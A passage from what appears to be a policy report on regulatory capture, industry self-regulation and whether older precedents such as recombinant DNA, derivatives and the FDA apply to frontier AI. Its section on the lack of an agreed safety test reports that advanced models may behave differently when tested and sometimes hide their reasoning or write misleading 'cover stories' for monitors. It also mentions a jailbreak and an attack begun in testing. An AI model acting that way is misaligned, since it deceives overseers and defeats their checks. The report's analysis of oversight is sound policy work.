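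There is also good evidence that a credible threat of law makes voluntary restraint hold, provided that officials can carry out the threat against a single company, as California could against Cruise in a day. A threat to legislate for a whole industry is weaker, and companies can reduce it without promising much. In a survey experiment described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), researchers asked people how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described voluntary schemes in which either half or all of the companies took part, using packaging with either 30 or 70 per cent recycled content. The number of companies taking part affected people's support for a law more than how much the companies promised. An industry that wants to avoid regulation may therefore do better with a weak pledge from all its companies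 than with a demanding one from half of them. Answers to a survey about packaging may not predict how people would react after a disaster, but legislators would be wise to check what a pledge requires before considering how many companies have signed it.

Having few firms probably helps, mainly by making agreements easier to reach and breaches easier to notice. It also raises each firm's share of the harm. If the whole $1 billion in the earlier example fell on the industry and was split equally, each of three firms would bear 33 per cent and would pause even if the others did not, but with four firms the share would fall to 25 per cent, too little for any to pause alone. Under an agreement that everyone kept, up to nine firms would be willing to pause. Much of the harm actually falls on outsiders, so the real limits on the number of firms would be lower. The cases support this condition only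 loosely. A small group of laboratories kept the 1974 pause, but Cruise and Waymo were almost alone in their market, and their rivalry gave Cruise a reason to keep driving.

Shared reputation is the least reliable of the four. It gives companies a reason to set up a scheme, as it did after Bhopal and Three Mile Island. But shared blame can then encourage cheating, because a careless firm bears only part of the damage from its own accident and careful firms bear the rest. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation. A very large company may bear enough of the collective damage to act regardless of what the others do. For other companies, shared reputation seems to produce real restraint only when somebody can identify and penalize the careless firm.

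### The five questions

| | Recombinant DNA | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the danger? | Scientists in the field | A fatal crash revealed it | A collision revealed it, though Cruise withheld details | Waymo, after incidents on the road |
| Who acted first? | The scientists | Uber | California | Waymo in April and May, California in November |
| Under what authority? | The scientists' own choice, then conditions on federal grants | The company's own choice, then a binding order | A binding order, then the company's own choice in other states | The company's own choice, then a binding order |
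| How long did the limit last? | About seven months for the full pause | Nine months, but permanently in Arizona | Cruise never resumed driverless rides | About two months from May. The November order has no end date |
| Who wrote the standing rule? | The NIH for researchers it funded, and Cambridge for everyone in the city | Nobody | California, whose permit rules already existed | California, under the same rules |

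## How far do companies shape the bodies that regulate them?

Inspections and the threat of penalties make companies more likely to keep their safety promises, but only if the officials in charge serve the public. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics often allege capture after a disaster, as congressional staff did after the 737 MAX crashes, but it is hard to prove.

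### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The best-known version of this idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is usually acquired by an industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in ProMarket). Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors and lets ten firms overcharge a million customers by $5 each. Each firm gains $500,000, enough to pay for a lobbyist, but no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $5. The firms therefore tend to win, even though the customers outnumber them.

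Stigler also thought that researchers should work out a law's real purpose from its effects. But almost every rule leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. The 1982 packaging rule, for example, suited Johnson & Johnson but also protected people who took painkillers.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

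1. Say what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of the move.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter accept that the third requirement will miss some real cases, because companies rarely document their efforts to weaken a rule. But they think false diagnoses are much more common. In 1927, for instance, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters, and scholars long treated this as a classic favour to existing stations. According to Moss and Carpenter, later research found no sign that the stations had applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

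Capture also comes in degrees. In a simplified version of Moss and Carpenter's formula, capture is weak if a rule's benefits still exceed its costs plus the damage done by industry influence, and strong if they fall short. Take a rule with benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million. If industry influence does $15 million of damage, the rule is still worth $25 million to the public, and abolishing it would be a mistake. If the damage is $50 million, the rule leaves the public $10 million worse off than no rule would. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation as the cure for capture, but it makes sense only when capture is strong, which Moss and Carpenter suspect is rare.

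Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep out competitors. In recent decades companies have more often tried to weaken rules that cost them money. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. Japan's nuclear regulator gave in to the utilities before the Fukushima accident, and that case comes close to meeting their test for corrosive capture. The 737 MAX is a less clear case because Boeing had deceived some of its regulators.

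### Money, jobs, information and shared outlook

Companies can donate to politicians' campaigns, and they can fund a regulator directly if they pay its budget. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator, seemed to offer lax supervision before 2008 to attract banks that would pay it fees.

Jobs matter when officials hope to work for the companies they regulate. Even an honest official may hesitate to annoy a future employer.

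Companies also have information that regulators need, and they can withhold some of it or send an agency more technical material than it can check. But relying on a company's information is not always a sign of capture, because in a complicated field the alternatives may be to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Companies can supply information about one another too, as Amazon did when it reported the Fable jailbreak.

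The last channel is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials who spend their days with bankers may come to believe sincerely that whatever helps banks helps the country. This is the hardest kind of capture to prove, and Kwak conceded in The Baseline Scenario's *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the difficult part of writing about it was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology."

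### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best measurements of this influence come from the jobs officials take after leaving government. At the US patent office, examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

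Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Within a technical field, applications reach examiners more or less at random, so an examiner cannot easily pick out the strong ones from a favoured firm. The researchers also compared each examiner's treatment of different firms, so a generally lenient examiner would not distort the result.

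There could be an innocent explanation. A firm might simply hire examiners who had always liked its work. Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann teaches, has noted that the approval figures alone cannot settle the examiners' motives. But the study contains several further tests:

- The same examiners granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the ZIP code of their future employer, where they might also have looked for work.
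- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were likelier to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often.

This is strong evidence that the hope of a job changes official decisions. It doesn't fit the Carpenter and Moss test neatly, because the firms may have done nothing except advertise vacancies. The public gets the same weak patents whether or not anyone intended it, so a system can fall short of the test's third requirement, which includes intent, and still clearly need fixing.

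The result may not apply to every agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research tended not to find capture among bank examiners, and that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hired the agency's tougher lawyers. Officials can advertise their skill by being strict as well as by being lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that the effects vary by agency.

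### The fight over derivatives, 1998–2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Banks trade many derivatives privately, or "over the counter," instead of on an exchange. By 1998, these private contracts had a face value of $29 trillion, according to *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the dispute. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wanted to ask whether the government was supervising them properly.

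Other officials tried to stop Born from asking. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said at a meeting that April that the financial community was "petrified," according to notes published in Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. His deputy, Lawrence Summers, reportedly called Born and said that 13 bankers in his office predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*.

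Born published her questions on 7 May. Within hours Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt said they had "grave concerns." The Treasury and its allies then drafted a law to stop the CFTC from making any rules while they studied the matter. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, wrote in an email that without a better justification the proposal "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation." In July Born told Congress that one bill would prevent her agency from acting even in a market emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

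In September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. The scare seemed to support Born, but the following month Congress barred her agency from acting for six months. She left in June 1999. That November her successor joined Summers, Greenspan and Levitt in signing *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets that recommended exempting many of the contracts from CFTC oversight. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000.

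The face value of the market grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of that year to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. In the crisis that followed, taxpayers rescued the insurer AIG, which had $79 billion of derivatives exposure to mortgage products.

*From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020) attributes the exemption to a change in what regulators believed. They had known since the early 1990s that derivatives could spread a crisis, but came to see derivatives mainly as a way to move risk to those who could bear it. An article in ProMarket also argues that ideology, not the banks, had captured Greenspan and his colleagues, who on this view made an honest mistake. However, Lockwood relied largely on public documents and accepts that these cannot show what officials privately thought.

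Kwak adds that a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision, and that there were plausible arguments for deregulation at the time. *Deregulation and the Subprime Crisis* (Mahoney, 2018) argues that the Act changed little because it confirmed existing practice, and that banning the private contracts would probably not have prevented the crisis. If Mahoney is right, the second part of the Carpenter and Moss test is not met. *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) instead blames the Act above all for the crisis. Stout says that she and others had foreseen the danger.

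Honest error probably explains the exemption better than capture does, since Greenspan already believed in free markets without persuasion from bankers. It explains the attempt to block Born's inquiry less well, because she had only asked questions, and officials who were confident of the answers could have let people reply. There is also direct evidence of industry pressure at that stage. Rubin later told the official inquiry into the crisis that the industry's opposition to regulation had been "insurmountable" while he was in office. He later earned more than $115 million at Citigroup, which looks bad but doesn't show his motives in 1998. Born thought some of her opponents were true believers and others wanted to keep the big banks happy.

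### What researchers have found in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do. These are reasons to look for capture, but not evidence that it has happened.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation, and about rules that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and the management of information in 9. The interviews help identify where influence might occur, but 17 opinions cannot show how often it succeeds.

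Later research has looked at what companies do. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence in news coverage of major AI events, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This approach can show that companies try to influence policy, but it is less suited to showing that a particular policy would have been different without their efforts.

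*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The paper found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through public comments alone by overwhelming them with technical information. It could not measure what companies told officials in private, where businesses with good access have less need to cite sources.

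Companies may also influence the research that others cite. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have worked for a large technology company or received money from one. It also reports that a prominent proposal for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers needed to know about these ties, even though they don't make the proposal wrong.

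### The executive order and the state bills

President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of his AI security order on 21 May 2026. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30.

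The wording may have softened too. News reports said the draft would let the government "vet" models for national security risks, but the signed order never uses the term, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

Policy therefore moved towards the industry's position, plausibly in part because of industry pressure. The test also requires showing that the public needed 90 days, which is harder. The government cleared both Fable and GPT-5.6 within three weeks of restricting them, so 30 days may be enough for a hacking review, though officials had seen GPT-5.6 earlier. A longer period would also have delayed access for defenders, and either version would have been voluntary. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, seems about right in calling the change "a minor win for the tech industry"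 and the order otherwise much the same.

The changes to state bills were larger. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before they passed it. New York's legislature approved a version of the RAISE Act that would have fined developers up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Hochul, and the final law reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

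The ban is the best candidate for corrosive capture in American AI policy so far. Elected legislators had passed it, which is reasonable evidence of what the public wanted, and the industry had campaigned against it. But Hochul was also under pressure from Trump, who had just ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. Without a record of her private discussions, nobody can say how much the lobbying changed.

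### AI companies' election spending

The industry has also spent heavily on the politicians who will write the next laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

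In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. So AI companies were not all pushing for the same policy, although the side that wanted lighter rules appears to have had much more money.

This spending is legal, and most of it is easier to trace than a private meeting. It can affect politicians who never face an attack, since a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it is too early to compare the donations with its votes.

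### Strict rules that suit large companies

A company that asks for regulation may be trying to burden its rivals. A safety review that costs $10 million would take 1 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $1 billion and 20 per cent from one that earns $50 million. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar claim about American textile firms, which stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once the large ones had paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the rule would have produced the same behaviour.

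AI developers may behave differently. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of regulatory capture, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It gives as much weight to the possibility that teachers, lawyers, doctors and other professionals would want a regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

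The state laws also put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so they seem unlikely to be meant to hurt small companies. A licence that every developer needed could serve that purpose. When a large AI company supports a rule, a useful check is therefore whether its smaller rivals would have to obey it too.

### Safety powers as rewards and punishments

In 2026 officials sometimes steered companies. Capture theory assumes the reverse, and the Carpenter and Moss definition does not cover this case. The strongest evidence is the California court ruling that one of the government's supply-chain designations of Anthropic was retaliation. The motives for the June export controls are less clear, since officials could cite a real jailbreak.

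An official who can punish one developer can also favour another, and the government's secret list of trusted partners would make this hard to detect. This power also gives companies a reason to please the administration in ways unrelated to safety. A company could also encourage officials to act against a competitor. There is no good evidence that this happened in June, and Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic.

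### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The strongest evidence is for independent auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a frontier model. But letting companies pick their auditors, as the White House accord of September 2026 apparently allows, worked badly in Gujarat.

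There is moderate evidence that in-house expertise helps agencies stay independent. Moss and Carpenter describe a comparison of federal agencies in which the FDA and two other public health bodies, which had built up their own scientific expertise, were more independent than the agency that regulates gun dealers. However, the comparison covered only four agencies, and gun dealers have unusually strong political allies. Expertise is also expensive to keep. In 2024, a patent examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm might offer a new patent attorney $160,000. Temporarily banning officials from taking such jobs would reduce the temptation, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that it could also discourage talented people from joining the patent office.

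Published reasons let courts, journalists and rival companies check a decision. The evidence for this comes mainly from case studies, including several in which a weakly organised public won after newspapers exposed a problem. But an agency can learn to write reasons that satisfy a judge without changing its mind. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Still, publishing reasons takes little effort, and the government published none for the June order against Anthropic or the August testing framework.

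Separate funding has the least direct evidence behind it. The Office of Thrift Supervision shows the danger of letting companies choose which regulator to pay. At the FDA, the deadlines that came with company fees may have done more harm than the fees. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and oversight, which would at least free a regulator from relying on the companies for its budget. But if the money came from Congress, the budget would depend on politicians who may have received donations from the same companies.

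## Do these precedents carry over to frontier AI?

Nobody can yet check a frontier model against a legal limit the way an auditor in Gujarat could check the smoke from a chimney. AI also differs from the older industries in who has the expertise, when outsiders first see the product, whether anyone can recall it and how fast it changes. The governments that might restrict the models also want to buy them and to stay ahead of their rivals.

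### No agreed test of safety

After the Comet crashes, British regulators could require a fatigue test that a cabin either passed or failed. AI developers still decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, which an American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), criticises. The proposal would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to publish a common hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

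Six months looks optimistic. Scientists usually know a good deal about a germ before they assign it a biosafety level, whereas a model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions it gets. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a reassuring result could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites researchers who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

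The lack of a test gives companies more influence over the standing rule, because a regulator with no threshold of its own will tend to adopt the developer's. But in the first days of a scare, the lack of a test can help the government. Officials took Fable offline in June without having to show that it had crossed any threshold, and Anthropic had none to cite in its defence.

A good test may also never appear unless a government demands one. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, waiting for an agreed test before regulating would be a mistake.

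### Expertise inside the companies

Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, but the FAA employed engineers who could have judged the software if they had seen accurate documents. Far fewer people outside the AI companies could do the same for a frontier model. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, warns that a regulator that depends on the industry for knowledge could be captured by it. The report recommends giving AI regulators at least as much funding as aviation or nuclear regulators. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, had more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

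This difference favours the companies, except where governments have secret knowledge of their own. The NSA knows things about hacking that no AI developer does, and nuclear weapons laboratories hold secrets that no developer should have. This is probably one reason the American interventions of 2026 all concerned hacking, while the companies judged for themselves whether their models might deceive them or escape their control.

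President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But Congress has not passed a law requiring this, so the demand may work only as long as companies are afraid to ignore it.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Drug companies need the FDA's permission before they test a new medicine on people. An AI developer can use a new model internally for months without asking anyone, and that use can still harm users of other companies' systems, as happened at Hugging Face.

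In November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were far more powerful than anything on sale. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees feared executives would put profits first.

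The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these fears are. But the sources knew about models that almost nobody else had seen, and neither company denied there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said, adding that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later Anthropic announced its limits on training, release and internal use.

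Anthropic's reply is right, and it shows a weakness in any system that controls only sales. A developer barred from selling a dangerous model could obey and still use it to build the next one. Merrell gave thalidomide to thousands of Americans as research tablets while Frances Kelsey was blocking its sale, and Congress closed that gap in 1962. No government has closed it for AI, which strongly favours the companies.

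### Weights that nobody can recall

In 1937 the FDA's inspectors recovered most of the unused Elixir Sulfanilamide by going from one buyer to the next. Inspectors could not recover a published model this way, because each person who downloads the weights can make more copies. Any effective decision has to be made before publication, and at present the developer usually makes it.

Open weights therefore weaken governments that rely on recalls, such as the European Commission. They also strengthen the case for a government decision before release, though the American testing framework reportedly excludes open models.

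### A new model every few months

The FAA took almost a decade to certify the 737 MAX 7. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Mythos 5 in June and had Mythos 5.1 in use by late September. A regulator that needed a year to review each model would still have been reviewing the first when the third came into use.

A regulator could instead approve the company's methods and let it check the individual models, much as the FAA does with Boeing, or it could approve any model similar enough to an earlier one. Both shortcuts leave much of the work to the developer. The FDA already uses the second for nearly all AI medical devices, which it clears mainly by checking whether they are equivalent to something on the market. But a small change in training can give a frontier model a new ability, so similarity to an earlier model is a poor guide to its risks.

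Rapid releases make it harder for governments to write standing rules but easier for them to get quick concessions. A month's delay matters little for an airliner that will sell for twenty years, but it may use up much of a model's time at the frontier. OpenAI therefore had a lot to lose by arguing with the White House over GPT-5.6, which may be why a mere request was enough.

### The state as customer and competitor

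The Atomic Energy Commission lost public trust because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The American government has similarly mixed interests in AI. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American developers' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

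An official who believes this has good reason to keep a model away from foreigners but little reason to slow work on the next one. This is roughly what happened in 2026, when Washington restricted who could use Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 but is not known to have delayed any training runs. Military rivalry leads governments to take more control over access, while companies still set the pace of development.

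### Should AI have an FDA?

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He wants companies to convince a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that he put the cost of doing so for a new drug at about a billion dollars and thought AI companies should face a requirement at least as demanding. He also guessed that the situation might become much worse within a year or two, because people were already using AI to improve AI.

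The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a more detailed case three years earlier. It compared general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and judged that their risks might be just as severe. It recommended requiring approval before sale, with outside audits and the burden of proof on the developer. Developers would also have to notify the regulator of large training runs.

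The American AI Now Institute is more cautious. It calls "FDA for AI" a crude formula but thinks the agency's history holds useful lessons. One is that a company will work hard to satisfy a regulator that can keep it out of the market, whereas large technology firms often treat fines as a budget item. Another is that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms. However, AI Now Institute (2024) points out that nobody agrees on what it would mean for an AI system to be effective. This is a serious difficulty for a general-purpose model, which might be excellent at chemistry and useless for legal work.

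The best-known critics of this approach are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists associated with Princeton. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think most risks depend on how people use a model, which its developer often cannot see. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the likely targets, such as with better email filters and software security, and they favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose licensing meant to stop powerful models from spreading, because they expect such licensing to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and to concentrate power in a few companies.

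Other critics doubt that a regulator could predict enough about how an AI system will behave before approving it. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that many AI medical devices become unpredictable only once in use, and therefore recommends closer monitoring after approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute partly agrees, warning that the FDA tests products for narrow purposes and might miss a general model's unexpected abilities. It also warns that compliance costs could favour large companies.

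In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would normally rely on existing laws for each industry. He thinks it is practical in principle to require an evaluation before a developer uses a model to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, largely welcomes the voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers as a path to self-regulation.

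A regulator like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, falls between these positions. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar. Such a body would use the companies' expertise, and compulsory membership would avoid the main fault of Responsible Care. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the members would be writing rules for themselves and their few competitors, and the system would depend heavily on its government supervisor.

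Much of this disagreement depends on where the danger arises. If it comes mainly from users, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals, banks and software firms need protection more than developers need licences. But that protection comes too late if a model can do serious damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. Hugging Face's own defences stopped it, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the attack began during a developer's tests, which laws on the use of AI in particular industries would not have covered. Hinton's approval system would probably have missed it too, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

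Approval before release would achieve very little for models that never go on sale, so the part of the FDA's system most worth copying may be its control over clinical trials. A regulator with that kind of power could set conditions for testing a dangerous model or using it for research, and could stop the work if the developer broke them. It would need far more expertise than any government has now and would have to work faster than the FDA.

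### Can one country's limit hold?

China could ground the 737 MAX without Boeing's consent because it controls its own airspace. Countries that import AI are in a weaker position. They can keep a model off their market, as the EU can, but they may not be able to examine it.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. One official explained it partly by saying "they're American companies," and said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and limited it to American organisations.

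That is a defensible reason for a short delay, since a model that finds flaws in software finds them in government software too. But the British institute is one of the few public bodies able to test such models, and an ally's testers could catch something the Americans had missed. By 11 October the administration had reportedly reversed the request. Britain was by then preparing to call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Before this dispute, British testers had needed only the developers' consent. The dispute showed that Washington could also shut them out, at least for a few weeks, without issuing an order.

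The United States cannot exclude China from frontier AI in the same way, and the two governments have started to talk. After a summit in Washington in September, both announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). But a week later the two sides had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

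Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails". But Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

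A warning channel could still help if a model escaped and attacked systems in both countries. But it does not limit what either country builds, and a government might hesitate to tell its main rival about an embarrassing failure.

Without an agreement, an American limit on release works only until someone else publishes a comparable model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American ones by some months. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months after an American one, a ban on the American model delays the spread of its abilities by at most six months. Defenders can use that time to repair their software, which was Anthropic's plan for Mythos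 Preview.

Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models that they have not released, so Chinese developers are further behind than a comparison of public models suggests and might need longer to catch up. Some may also learn from American models by training on their answers, which they cannot do if the models stay private. Restrictions on chips may widen the gap, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. An American limit on the most advanced models could therefore hold for a while without China's agreement, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead, and officials who regard that lead as their best defence will be reluctant to do that.

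### Are the famous scares a fair sample?

Historians and journalists tend to remember a scare if it led to a new law or agency. Thalidomide is famous partly because of the 1962 amendments. A scare that faded after a month leaves little to write about, so a collection of well-known cases will exaggerate how often governments make the rules.

The bias can be large. Suppose 100 scares occur and 10 lead to new laws. If people remember nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, half of the 18 scares they remember led to laws, compared with one in ten of all scares.

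Successful restraint by companies is even easier to miss, because there may be no scare at all if an engineer finds a fault and the company quietly delays the product. Failures can also stay hidden. If California's attorney general is right about OpenAI's tests, a study of only the public cases of lost control would cover about a third of the total, selected mostly by the company.

A fair sample would have to be a set of events chosen before anyone looked at what followed them. For aviation, a researcher could take every serious accident and near miss that investigators recorded over twenty years. For medicines, the researcher could take every drug for which a new danger was discovered after approval. The researcher would then ask the same questions about each event, including the many that led to nothing. For AI, this would require a compulsory register of incidents, including those inside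 companies.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see which ones changed what politicians paid attention to. The differences depended partly on deaths and damage, but also on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes had proposals for reducing the damage and pressed for them after each earthquake. No equally organised group did this for hurricanes, so Congress concentrated more on relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 helped end more than a decade of deadlock over oil pollution, and Congress passed a law the following year.

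In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments learn from such events. He found that a disaster can make change possible without guaranteeing it, and that the changes often draw on ideas already in circulation. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this pattern, since reform bills were already pending in Congress both times. Many proposals for AI are already in circulation too, including the kill switch bill and Amodei's five elements, but their supporters disagree about what the law should do.

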